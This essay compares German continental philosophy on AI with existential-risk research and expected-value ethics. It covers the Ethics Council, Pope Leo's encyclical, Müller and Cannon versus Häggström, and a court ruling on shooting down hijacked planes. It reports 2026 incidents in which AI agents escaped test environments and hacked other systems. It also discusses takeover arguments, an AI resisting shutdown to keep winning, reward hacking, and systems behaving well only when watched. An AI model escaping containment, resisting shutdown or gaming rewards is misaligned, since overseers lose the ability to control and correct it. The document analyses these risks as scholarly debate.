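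Metzinger later served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. In a 2019 article in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he criticized the group's ethics guidelines, partly for ignoring long-term risks, and accused the industry of using ethics as decoration, citing Facebook's gift to Munich. He shared AlgorithmWatch's suspicion of companies and Bostrom's interest in the distant future, a combination few others in the debate have held. His greatest worry, though, is that engineers will create conscious machines and, with them, an enormous amount of suffering.

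Vincent Müller was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute before he returned to Germany. Since 2022 he has held a Humboldt Professorship in Erlangen, which gives a philosopher up to €3.5 million of federal money over five years. He doubts the usual argument for existential risk, as his paper with Cannon shows. The German state still funded his centre for the philosophy of AI, which hired Dung.

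In *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* (2024), Dung argues that AI may well take power from humanity within this century, a more alarming conclusion than his employer's. He wrote the paper at a German university, so researchers in German posts can defend such views, although it probably helped that the head of the centre had spent years in Oxford.

Torres, an American who once defended longtermism and wrote a textbook on existential risk, took a doctorate in Hannover and became one of longtermism's fiercest critics. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023), a long history of how people have thought about the end of humanity, discusses Anders and Jonas alongside Bostrom.

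Dung, Vincent Müller, Metzinger and Torres all write fluent English and argue in the analytic manner, by stating premises and testing them one at a time. Their views differ. Dung accepts the argument that AI threatens human control, Müller doubts it, Metzinger cares most about suffering, and Torres thinks longtermism itself is dangerous. German public universities supported all four at some point, but only some of them worked with institutions funded by effective altruists.

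Whether existential risk researchers respond to a critic seems to depend more on analytic style than on language. *Calamity Theory*, by Schuster and Woods, is in English, but these researchers have hardly responded to its criticism of their whole way of thinking. Vincent Müller and Cannon, who attack one premise, have received much more attention.

Training of this kind is partly social, because students learn it from the department they happen to join, but it also affects what they regard as an argument. Someone who has learned to ask which premise is false will find Heidegger frustrating, while a reader of Heidegger may feel that the premises already assume too much. These four people were chosen because they crossed between the two fields, so their cases can't prove the point. A fair test would also include scholars who tried to cross and gave up. Still, the four cases suggest that philosophical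 training mattered more than the social explanation claims, and that money and language mattered less.

### Movement in 2026

German industry has recently taken up the subject. In July 2026 Bitkom, an association of more than 2,000 technology companies, published *Make AGI preparedness a national priority*. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Bitkom thinks AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or sooner, and that this is reason enough to prepare. It complains that the possibility has "barely featured" in German political debate.

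Most of Bitkom's six recommendations concern competitiveness. It wants simpler rules for building data centres and using data, more venture capital, more public spending on AI and more skilled workers. It lists loss of control over misaligned AI as one danger among several, but its first request, for more data centres, suggests that extinction is not its main concern. Bitkom points out that its proposals would be worthwhile even if AGI came much later, and its members would profit from most of them.

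The sixth recommendation is closer to AI safety. The government's National Security Council has decided to create a German AI Security Institute, and Bitkom wants it to resemble the British one, with at least €100 million to start and €75 million a year afterwards. The yearly sum would be more than 37 times the Ethics Council's budget for 2025. If parliament agreed, Germany would have a well-funded public body able to test the most advanced models, and the old contrast between American donors and German ministries would be much weaker.

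Bitkom, a German trade association, relies on surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites and groups such as Epoch AI, an American research organisation that Open Philanthropy has supported. Work that existential risk donors paid for thus reached German policymakers through Bitkom, with little involvement from ethicists and without first passing through universities or ethics councils. Bitkom asks for technical talent but does not mention philosophers.

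The ethicist Alena Buyx chaired the Ethics Council when it left superintelligence out of its 2023 Opinion. In September 2026 she expressed concern about the global race to develop AI and said scientists had been warning of uncontrollable risks for many years, according to *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken* (2026).

Fersen (2026) writes in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* that much of the German public still takes talk of superintelligence for a Silicon Valley sales brochure. He replies that companies do advertise superintelligence as a product, but fight the people who warn against it. If he is right about the public, a translated book or a new institute will have limited effect, because many Germans have already heard the warning and dismissed it as marketing.

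## Whether machines can be the kind of thing that threatens us

Germans who regard talk of superintelligence as marketing also have a philosophical argument. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, published a short paper called *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* in September 2025. In it, the Tübingen ethicist Jessica Heesen writes that AI understands nothing and only calculates patterns. She says it processes traffic lights and love poems the same way, and neither means anything to it. She adds that it can't hope, because it has nothing to lose. She considers superintelligence only an interesting thought experiment.

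If Heesen is right, existential risk researchers are studying a danger that will never exist, and continental scholars lose little by ignoring them. That would be a better reason for their lack of engagement than money or language.

### Why a machine might be only a tool

Many continental scholars hold some version of this argument:

1. Intelligence in the full sense requires a living body, experience, sensitivity to reasons, and responsibility for what one does.
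2. Machines have none of these.
3. Machines are therefore tools, however well they perform.
4. Tools have no aims of their own, so any danger comes from the people who make, own and use them.

The German Ethics Council defended much of this in its 2023 Opinion. It prefers the older word "reason" to "intelligence", which it considers necessary for reason but not sufficient. It says "intelligence" is best taken as a metaphor when applied to machines.

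The Council distinguishes theoretical reason, which people use to work out what is true, from practical reason, which they use to work out how to act responsibly and lead a fulfilling life. It grants that what AI systems do resembles theoretical reason in some ways, since they process information, draw conclusions and follow rules consistently. But it holds that the systems of 2023 did not understand meanings or refer to anything beyond language, and so could not replace human judgement.

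The Council thinks machines are even further from having practical reason. It lists eight abilities that practical reason needs, including empathy, weighing conflicting values, justifying a moral judgement, and enough impulse control to act on that judgement. These abilities depend on one another, and people develop them by growing up with a body in a particular society. The Council therefore doubts that even a very complex machine could have them.

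The Council defines action just as strictly, as activity that is purposive, intentional and controlled. Because it assumes that machines have no intentions, it concludes that they do not act and cannot be responsible for anything.

The Council uses a thought experiment by John Searle to show that fluent behaviour doesn't prove understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room and answers questions in Chinese by following a set of instructions. The answers look fluent from outside, but the person understands none of them. The Council attributes the knowledge of Chinese to the people who wrote the instructions.

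This last step fits modern AI badly, because nobody writes the instructions that such a system follows. The Council itself mentions MuZero, a program that beats the best human players at chess and Go. MuZero learned both games by playing against itself, without its developers giving it the rules. They would lose to it at either game, so its skill can't simply be knowledge they passed on to it.

### What Leo says about AI in paragraphs 98 and 99

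Pope Leo reaches a similar conclusion in paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that AI systems merely imitate some functions of human intelligence, though they often surpass it in speed and computing capacity. They have no body or conscience, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work or friendship mean. They also "do not understand what they produce". The Council argues from philosophy, while Leo relies more on how people mature through relationships, mistakes and forgiveness.

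Paragraph 98, just before it, is much more cautious. Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. He adds that even the designers of these systems have a limited understanding of them, because they "cultivate" a system more than they build it. Scientists do not yet know how the systems represent things internally or what their computations do.

Häggström finds the two paragraphs in tension, though he doesn't call them contradictory. Leo could reconcile them by arguing that we can know what a thing lacks without knowing how it works. People knew that a stomach does not fall in love long before they knew how it digests food, and Leo believes on religious grounds that a machine lacks what makes a person. But he can't infer from that belief what a machine will be able to do, and paragraph 98 is a good reason not to guess.

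### How readers explained the missing superintelligence

Häggström calls the position in paragraph 99 "intelligence denial" and suspects that it explains why the letter never mentions superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI can only imitate intelligence may easily assume that it will never be capable enough to challenge humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise thinks that Leo never has to discuss existential risk because he declares, with little argument, that AI is and always will be a tool. He also quotes the American policy writer Dean Ball, who called the paragraph an "axiomatic denial of AI cognition".

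A Christian effective altruist who summarised the letter noticed that Leo writes about what people do with AI and how it affects society, but says little about AI as an agent. The same reader thought Leo had left open whether a future machine with a body and experience of its own might be intelligent in his sense. Transformer complained that parts of the letter read like an AI ethics paper from 2022.

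Paragraph 99 can't be the whole explanation, because *Antiqua et nova* also denies that machines have human intelligence and still discusses the danger. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, fears machines without considering them persons. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he calls for binding international treaties and red lines under independent oversight, so that "our machines remain our servants". Yet when he recommended the encyclical to scientists in *Nature*, he described it as a diagnosis of "who governs AI and on whose behalf", according to Zeale's *Nature op-ed*.

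Caution may have played a part. Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, which appeared before the encyclical, predicted that the Vatican would be reluctant to speak too soon about a concept as contested as superintelligence, in case later developments contradicted it. The worry is sensible, because encyclicals are meant to last for generations. But a pope can warn of a danger without predicting it, as popes have done with nuclear war. Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, thinks the Church will soon need another encyclical on the subject.

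### Understanding and winning

The argument that machines are only tools conflates the claim that machines do not understand anything with the claim that they cannot outdo people in ways that matter. The second claim doesn't follow from the first.

A chess program can beat the world champion even though it has never enjoyed a victory or dreaded a defeat, and may have no inner life at all. A mathematical proof is valid if each step follows from the ones before, whether or not its author felt anything while writing it. If a machine needs no understanding to win at chess or prove theorems, it might also need none to win a price war or break into a computer network.

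Bostrom defined superintelligence to avoid this dispute. As Müller and Cannon point out, his definition concerns performance and leaves open whether such a system would be conscious. In an endnote he adds that machines could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, but that this seems irrelevant to his book.

Bostrom's worry is compatible with the Ethics Council's own definitions. The Council calls an AI system narrow if it simulates human abilities in one field, and broad if it does so in many. These differ only in degree, while strong AI would differ in kind because it would have mental states, insight and emotions. A system could therefore outperform people at almost everything and still not be strong AI. The Council even considers machines that carry out complex operations that change the world, and says only that they would not do so intentionally.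 People could still lose their jobs, a war or their country to such a machine.

In one passage, however, the Council moves from what machines can understand to what they can do. It argues that because human thinking depends on a body, machines can't simulate thinking as such, and that this limits how far engineers can develop AI. The argument is plausible for comforting a dying patient, where having a body and knowing that one will also die may well matter. It is much weaker for planning a cyberattack. To make the argument work, the Council would have to identify which dangerous tasks require a body, which it doesn't do in its summary.

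Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher in Göttingen, makes a similar argument in the paper by Plattform Lernende Systeme. She describes AI as more than an ordinary tool but less than a human subject, and concludes that a superintelligence that wants to destroy humanity is unlikely. But existential risk researchers mostly fear systems that would harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Misselhorn also calls a lack of predictability and control a structural feature of AI, which is very close to what AI safety researchers say. She may differ from them mainly over how much damage an uncontrolled system could do.

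Things without understanding have threatened people before. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone, though a virus has no intentions. Carlsmith argues that an AI that sought power would also work against the people trying to stop it. It would not need feelings to do this, just as a chess program does not need them to counter its opponent's moves.

### Who answers for a machine's behaviour

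A continental scholar can accept all this and still object to calling an AI system an agent. The word suggests that the system itself did the harm, which helps its builders escape blame. The Ethics Council warns that people who trust software too readily begin to treat it as a "quasi-actor" and unconsciously leave responsibility to it. The Council wants to reserve the word "action" for humans because machines now imitate human activity convincingly.

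Companies have already tried this excuse. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he claimed it, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal called this argument remarkable and ordered the airline to pay.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine whether the most sophisticated robots should become "electronic persons", liable for any damage they cause. The next year, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter. Critics feared that manufacturers would use this status to avoid paying for harm their products caused. The Commission did not take up the idea.

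This objection is stronger than the argument from the body because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. A system's makers would gain more from blaming it as it became more capable.

A thing can act against its owner's wishes while the owner remains responsible for what it does. Under the German Civil Code, someone who keeps a dog as a pet is liable if it bites a visitor, even if the owner was careful. The law is strict because animals do things nobody told them to do. A judge doesn't have to decide whether the dog understood what it was doing, and a dog can be dangerous even though it can't be guilty.

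Calling AI a tool also gives its makers an excuse. The maker of a hammer is not to blame if a customer hits someone with it, and if AI is only a tool, developers can likewise blame their users. But in the hacking incidents of 2026, nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack other companies, so if danger lies with the people who use AI, there is no one obvious to blame. The natural people to hold responsible are those who trained and tested the agents, because they knew such systems might slip out of control.

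The Council's account of responsibility supports the view that taking a system's independence seriously increases its maker's responsibility. The Council says that people may have to answer for results they did not intend but could have foreseen, and links this to negligence. A developer who has read the warnings of existential risk researchers can hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable.

Regulators seem to see no conflict here. Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside EU law. If they are right, that exemption would protect the companies regardless of what anyone called their systems.

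Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a victim can sue and a court can enforce its judgement. This limit matters more to existential risk researchers than to most lawyers, because neither would be possible after the kind of catastrophe these researchers fear. Deciding in advance who is responsible is still useful, since companies that expect to pay for damage take more care, but it can't replace finding out whether a system is safe.

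### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The Council thinks machines are too unlike people to act. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine similar enough to people to escape human control would also be able to think about right and wrong.

In Müller and Cannon's example, a program that plays Go becomes dangerous only once it reasons beyond the game and concludes, say, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They compare this with the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and a general, who decides which battles are worth fighting. They argue that a program that can reason as broadly as the general should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth what it would take.

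Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the usual account of existential risk, it could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill all humans to improve its chances of winning. But apparently it could never work out that an honest win is more honourable than a bought one, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

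Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider all these thoughts, but the question is whether it would accept them. More intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. Similarly, if "matters more" means "leads to more wins", a program whose only goal is winning would correctly reject the claim that some things matter more than Go.

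Like Bostrom, he expects an AI to keep its present goal in nearly every case, because an AI whose only goal is paperclips would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would bring. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and offers a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

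Häggström admits that his reply partly assumes its conclusion, that a very intelligent machine can have a fixed goal of this kind. The reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. Even then, people might not be safe. If the moral truth were that only pleasure counts, a perfectly moral machine might replace human beings with something that feels more pleasure.

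In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues against the claim that whoever knows the moral truth will act on it. A person could write excellent papers on ethics and not care about doing what is right. Some philosophers deny that such a person makes genuine moral judgements, because they think a genuine judgement always brings some motivation with it. Dung answers that if they are right, a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone has merely failed to make a genuine moral judgement, which he calls "not comforting."

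The same reply works against the Council's definition of action. If a machine disables a power grid, the Council can say that the machine did not, strictly speaking, act, but people still lose power.

The American philosopher Peter Railton has a better reason for hope, suggesting that learning what matters morally and learning how the world works may depend on each other. As Dung reports, Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers would find it hard to produce great general intelligence without some moral sensitivity, at least by default. Dung replies that being sensitive to moral considerations is different from caring about them. This reply answers the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but it doesn't show that an indifferent one is likely.

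Experience with clever people doesn't settle the matter either. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis. But Heidegger did, as did Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

Dung finds some support for his view in how developers train AI with rewards. They can train much the same system to pursue very different rewards, and some systems have become extremely good at collecting video game points by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether such training could also produce a system that handles a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If only a few kinds of reward can produce such a system, the goals it could end up with might also be limited.

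Müller and Cannon disagree with existential risk researchers less than their conclusion suggests. They accept that a highly capable machine without general intelligence could do severe, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that it would be a superintelligence, a distinction that would matter little to a government preparing for such a machine. Dung adds that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better at a few strategically important things.

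This was also a real exchange. Müller and Cannon thanked Häggström for comments on their draft, and he thanked Müller for comments on his reply. Cannon took the paper to LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, hoping its users would catch mistakes. But none of the three needed the Council's ideas about the body or Leo's about the soul. The dispute brought a critic in the German-speaking world closer to existential risk research without bringing the continental tradition closer.

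### What AI systems did in 2026

In a September 2025 paper from Plattform Lernende Systeme, the Darmstadt computer scientist Kristian Kersting wrote that AI systems do not think logically and fail when faced with something new, a claim that recent events can test. The paper also expressed doubt that AI would ever be capable of transformative creativity, defined as fundamentally rethinking established conventions.

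In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. According to Aaronson's blog post "The Mathocalypse", Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Kersting's description no longer fits systems that can do this. His advice to combine such systems with logical reasoning has held up better, since OpenAI supplied its proof in a form that a logical checking program can verify.

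The system may not have understood its proof. If it did not, then understanding is not necessary to prove something that the best human specialists had failed to prove for decades, and we can infer little about what else a machine might do from its lack of understanding.

Mathematics, like programming, is a favourable case for machines because a computer can check the answers. A defender of the Council could reasonably say that the proofs concern theoretical reason, not practical reason. That position is much narrower than denying that machines can think or invent, and it still allows that they can do dangerous work such as hacking.

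The agents that left their test environments are more direct evidence against the idea that only users are dangerous. A steam boiler can explode without being an agent, but it doesn't look for another way out when an engineer closes a valve. These agents, while pursuing a task, got past obstacles that people had deliberately put in their way. Whether or not this counts as action, people trying to contain such a system have to anticipate what it will try next, as they would with an opponent.

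The incidents support the claim that capable systems can escape control, but they give little evidence that an escaped system would try to rule people or could defeat them.

### What would change each side's mind

Only some continental claims can be tested against evidence. If thinking without a body has a limit, machines should keep failing at work that needs judgement in unfamiliar situations. An AI system that ran a large hospital well for several years, dealing with strikes, epidemics and grieving families, would be strong evidence against such a limit. So would one that won a series of difficult negotiations against experienced people.

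By the same test, existential risk researchers would have good reason to lower their estimates if AI continued to improve at mathematics and programming but made little progress over the next few years at managing people or responding to surprises. A takeover would require much more than technical skill.

They should also become less worried if more capable systems proved easier to control, escaping less often even when they had more freedom and more opportunities to do so. Evidence for Railton's idea should reassure them too. To test it, researchers could train systems towards many different goals and see whether the more intelligent ones tended to give up harmful goals on reflection, including when they had no sign that anyone was watching. A system that behaved well only when observed would be evidence against the idea, so researchers would need to examine systems' internal workings as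 well as their behaviour.

No behaviour could refute the claim that machines have no experiences or no soul. Leo could watch an AI run a hospital and still say that it did not know what it was to be ill. He might be right, but because his belief is compatible with anything the machine does, it gives him no grounds for expecting the machine to fail. In paragraph 98 he already accepts that statements about AI can quickly go out of date, so he could add a warning about superintelligence without withdrawing anything he says about the human person.

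## Whether lives and futures may be added up

If Leo added a warning about superintelligence, he would still have to say how much people should give up to avoid the danger. Existential risk researchers often answer by multiplying the number of lives at stake by the change in the probability of catastrophe. German judges and ethics commissions refuse to offset one person's life against another's, at least when saving some people means killing others. The two sides could still disagree about this after reading each other's books carefully.

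### Bostrom's hundred million lives

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that the earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. That makes ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10^16 lives. He considered the number conservative because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers.

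He then asked what it would be worth to lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8. Multiplying this by 10^16 lives gives 10^8, or a hundred million lives in expectation. An expected value is an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving ten people counts as saving one.

The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion needs five assumptions:

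1. Lives add up without limit, so losing two million is exactly twice as bad as losing one million.
2. A life counts the same whenever it takes place.
3. If people who could have lived never come into existence, the loss is comparable to the death of people who are alive.
4. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth as much as the certainty of a proportionally smaller one.
5. If humanity escapes the catastrophe in question, it will live out the whole billion years.

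Most people accept that a life matters about as much whenever it is lived, since it is plainly wrong to bury poison that will kill a child in 200 years. The assumption about people who never exist is much more controversial, because a couple who decide against having a child have done nothing like killing one.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that people have inflated estimates of this kind. The assumption that humanity will survive for a billion years shows how large the inflation can be. If every century carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would last about a hundred more centuries on average, which makes 10^11 lives instead of 10^16. Lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 would then be worth about a thousand lives, not a hundred million.

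Defenders of the calculation usually reply that the danger is concentrated in our time, and that the risk will fall to almost nothing once people learn to control their technology or settle other planets. They may be right, but the figure of a hundred million lives then depends on a forecast about the very distant future that nobody can check.

In UMBAU's *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay for an art and design university in Karlsruhe, Yannick Nepomuk Fritz (2023) objects to adding up lives and futures at all. He follows John Rawls, who argued that a total can look good while a minority does badly, and Bernard Williams, who argued that people responsible for everything they fail to prevent can no longer live by their own commitments. Extinction would spare nobody, so Rawls's point applies less to extinction itself than to who bears the burden of preventing it.

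### The hijacked plane

A German law of January 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if hijackers were going to use it to kill people on the ground. Adding up lives seems easy in this case, because the people on the ground are alive and may number thousands, while the passengers will probably die within minutes whatever the government does.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (Federal Constitutional Court) struck the provision down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Applying the object formula, the court held that the hijackers already treat the passengers as objects, and that the state would do the same if it killed them "as a means to save others".

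The court then turned to the arguments for shooting the plane down. It called the claim that passengers consent to the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It answered the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway by saying that the constitution protects a life however little of it remains, and that officials can seldom be sure the passengers are doomed. A pilots' association had told the judges that an interceptor's crew can see little of what happens on board the hijacked plane, and that the hijackers' aims often remain guesswork until the end. The court also accepted that the state must protect the people on the ground and has wide discretion in how it does so, but held that it may use only means the constitution allows.

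The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that is unmanned or carries only attackers. They reasoned that attackers can turn back at any moment, and that the state respects them as responsible people when it holds them to their choice. The whole provision was still void, because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it.

In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, a fighter pilot shoots down a plane with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a stadium. When German television showed a film of the play in 2016 and let viewers give the verdict, about 87 per cent acquitted the pilot. Acquitting him is compatible with the ruling, since the court expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who gives or carries out an order to shoot down such a plane. Still, the vote suggests that the ban on offsetting lives owes more to German law and philosophy than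 to a feeling all Germans share.

The ruling also lets the state count lives in many decisions. It prevents parliament from authorising the killing of innocent people, but a health minister with money for one new hospital may build it where it will save the most patients. Bostrom's calculation is mainly about where to put money and effort, so a government could follow it for years without doing anything the court forbade.

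Häggström describes a case where the calculation and the ruling do conflict. In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the head of the CIA tells the American president that an unidentified madman, at an unknown location in Germany, is building a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A one-in-a-million risk to 10^16 lives is an expected loss of ten billion lives. Germany has about 80 million people, so destroying the country would result in fewer expected deaths. Häggström told the story to warn people who might use Bostrom's argument to guide policy.

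### Attacks on the community itself

The Bundesverfassungsgericht left one argument for sacrifice undecided, that the constitution obliges individuals to give up their lives if that is the only way to protect the community and its legal order from an attack aimed at destroying both. The court wrote that it did not need to settle this because the law dealt with serious accidents and crimes, and even a politically motivated hijacking does not threaten the existence of the state. It also limited its reasoning to deployments outside a war.

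An AI takeover would be much closer to this undecided case than a hijacking is. The ruling therefore does not settle what a government may do to its citizens when the alternative is the end of the country or of humanity. It does not support Bostrom either, because the court did not say that such a duty exists or that the number of lives saved would create one.

It is also unclear which catastrophes the exception, if there is one, would cover. An asteroid strike is not an attack, and a machine that disempowers people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal may not be aiming at the collapse of the legal order. If machines have no intentions, as the German Ethics Council holds, then they can't aim at anything, and the exception would apply only when people were behind the attack.

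### What the driving commission allowed

In 2016 the federal transport ministry (BMVI) appointed a commission to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its members included a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and Grunwald. In one of the 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI 2017), the commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

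The commission reconciled the two by asking what people know when they decide. Suppose new software lowers every road user's yearly risk of death from four in 100,000 to three. When engineers write it, nobody knows whom the cars will hit, so everyone has a reason to want the software, including the people it will kill. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom doctors cannot identify beforehand. On the road, however, the victims are identifiable, and the commission refused to let a car kill one person to save several others.

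The distinction is hard to maintain, because a program that minimises injuries has to contain instructions for such moments. If several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only affect how many of them die, the members thought it reasonable to demand the course that leads to the fewest deaths. They did not reach full consensus on this and asked for more research.

Commission member Lütge (2017) writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that few if any ethics codes this broad had preceded regulation. On 23 August 2017, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Official German ethics thus permits some counting of lives, as long as it lowers the risk for everyone equally and singles nobody out.

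Research that makes an AI catastrophe less likely easily passes this test. Two further rules would be awkward for AI companies if a government extended them from cars to AI. The commission would license automated driving only if it does less harm than human drivers, and it would forbid those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. A company that creates a risk of human extinction imposes that risk on everyone, including the many people who never agreed to it.

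But the commission's reasoning covers only people who already face a risk. It supports a calculation like Gowers's, which counts the eight billion people now alive, but it gives no weight to Bostrom's 10^16 possible people.

### Jonas's fear and his ban on wagers

Jonas was as concerned about the distant future as Bostrom but did not calculate. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his main book in the Claremont Review of Books, his heuristic of fear requires people to imagine a threat and also train themselves to be moved by what may happen to later generations, because otherwise the forecast only satisfies their curiosity.

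People who follow this advice will sometimes raise false alarms, and Jonas defended them. He wrote that they prophesy doom to avert it, so it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because things did not turn out so badly.

One good reason to give the worse forecast more weight, as he recommended, is that people who miss a benefit can often get it later, but nobody can reverse extinction.

Jonas also set a limit on gambling with other people's interests, which people do often, for instance when a government goes to war. In a passage reprinted in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018), a collection of excerpts for students in Vienna, he argues that people may stake everything others have only to avert the greatest evil, never to bring about the greatest good. In his view, the great ventures of technology fail this test because people undertake them to improve on what they already have.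 He adds that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

The number of future people plays no part in Jonas's argument. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, quotes his admission that what does not exist has no claim to exist. A small human population that lasted would satisfy Jonas as much as a vast one, while Bostrom would think the small one had lost almost all its potential value.

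### A gamble with a 1 per cent risk

Suppose a company could release an AI system that cures most diseases. People now alive have 40 healthy years left on average and would gain ten more, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the system kills everyone. The table compares four versions of this gamble. The last three also include Bostrom's 10^16 future people, with 100 healthy years each if they live and zero if they never do.

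| Version | Average years if people refuse | Average years if they accept now | Highest expected value | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 40 | 49.5 | Accept | Refuse |
| Future people count, but only people now alive gain | 100 | 99 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Every generation gains ten years | 100 | 108.9 | Accept | Refuse |
| Every generation gains ten years, and a century of research would halve the risk | 109.45, if they accept after the research | 108.9 | Wait, then accept | Refuse |

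Counting future people therefore often makes those who add up lives more cautious, because extinction becomes a far greater loss and delay a small one by comparison. Bostrom drew this conclusion in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, where he valued reducing existential risk by one percentage point more highly than reaching the stars ten million years sooner. Fritz cites the paper's claim that every century of delay in settling space loses 10^38 lives, and takes it as a demand to expand. He leaves out that Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed.

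On AI today, Jonas and Bostrom would thus both tell the company to wait, but their advice would differ once waiting no longer made the system safer. Jonas would refuse even a tenth of a per cent risk of extinction. Someone who maximises expected value would accept any risk below about 9 per cent in the version where every generation gains ten years, and any risk below 50 per cent if the system made every future life twice as good.

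Bostrom's view implies that refusing forever could itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. Jonas asked only that human life remain genuine, so he would see no such loss.

### Sacrificing the present and replacing humans

Expected-value reasoning can also justify large sacrifices by people now alive. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. If there are 10^24 future lives, every $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion people, far more than $100 spent on malaria bednets. Fritz mistakes the 0.001 per cent for the risk itself, which would make the result ten billion, but his objection applies to either number. He cites Karl Popper, who rejected treating one generation's suffering as a means to a later generation's happiness.

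Jonas demanded sacrifices too. He warned, in a passage that Gabriel reprints, that the duty to preserve humanity may require greater sacrifices than all earlier efforts to improve its condition required. He even considered whether an autocratic government could impose them more easily, and critics have accused him of authoritarianism. He rejected the Marxist states of his time because they worshipped technology and promised a utopia. So he and Bostrom both ask people today to make sacrifices for the future, but Jonas asks for them only to preserve humanity.

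The two sides disagree most sharply about what should survive. Bostrom's largest estimate is 10^54 years of life, experienced by simulated human brains. If such minds were happier and more numerous than biological people, replacing us would increase the total. Fritz asks when human beings would stop being a means to this posthuman future and begin to live for their own sake. He also recalls that eugenicists claimed to be saving humanity from decline. Their example shows why it is useful to have a rule that protects individuals even after someone has persuaded a government that the species is at stake.

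Jonas's ban protects humanity's essence as well as its existence, so it rules out replacing humans with better minds, even contented ones. He argued that engineers could have designed the new beings to be content, and that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation". This is a strong reply to anyone who measures success only by satisfaction. But Jonas then has to say what belongs to the human essence, which people disagree about. He might have had trouble explaining why curing an inherited disease leaves the essence intact while doubling the human lifespan damages it.

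### Tiny probabilities and total bans

With 10^16 future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten million is worth a billion lives. By this reasoning, there is no reason to prefer saving a billion living people from certain death. With larger numbers of future people, even extremely small probabilities outweigh everything else. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in a 2009 dialogue, in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal a huge reward tomorrow in return for his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can raise the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

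The simplest reply is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring those below one in 10,000. But if a thousand laboratories each created a risk of one in 20,000, each could ignore its own risk even though the total would be about 5 per cent.

Another reply is to keep the calculation but forbid certain means. MacAskill thinks that people who justify harming others by pointing to good consequences are almost always wrong in practice, and he wants them to respect rights. Respecting rights would protect the Germans in Häggström's story. It also brings MacAskill fairly close to the Constitutional Court, although the court's ban does not depend on what usually happens.

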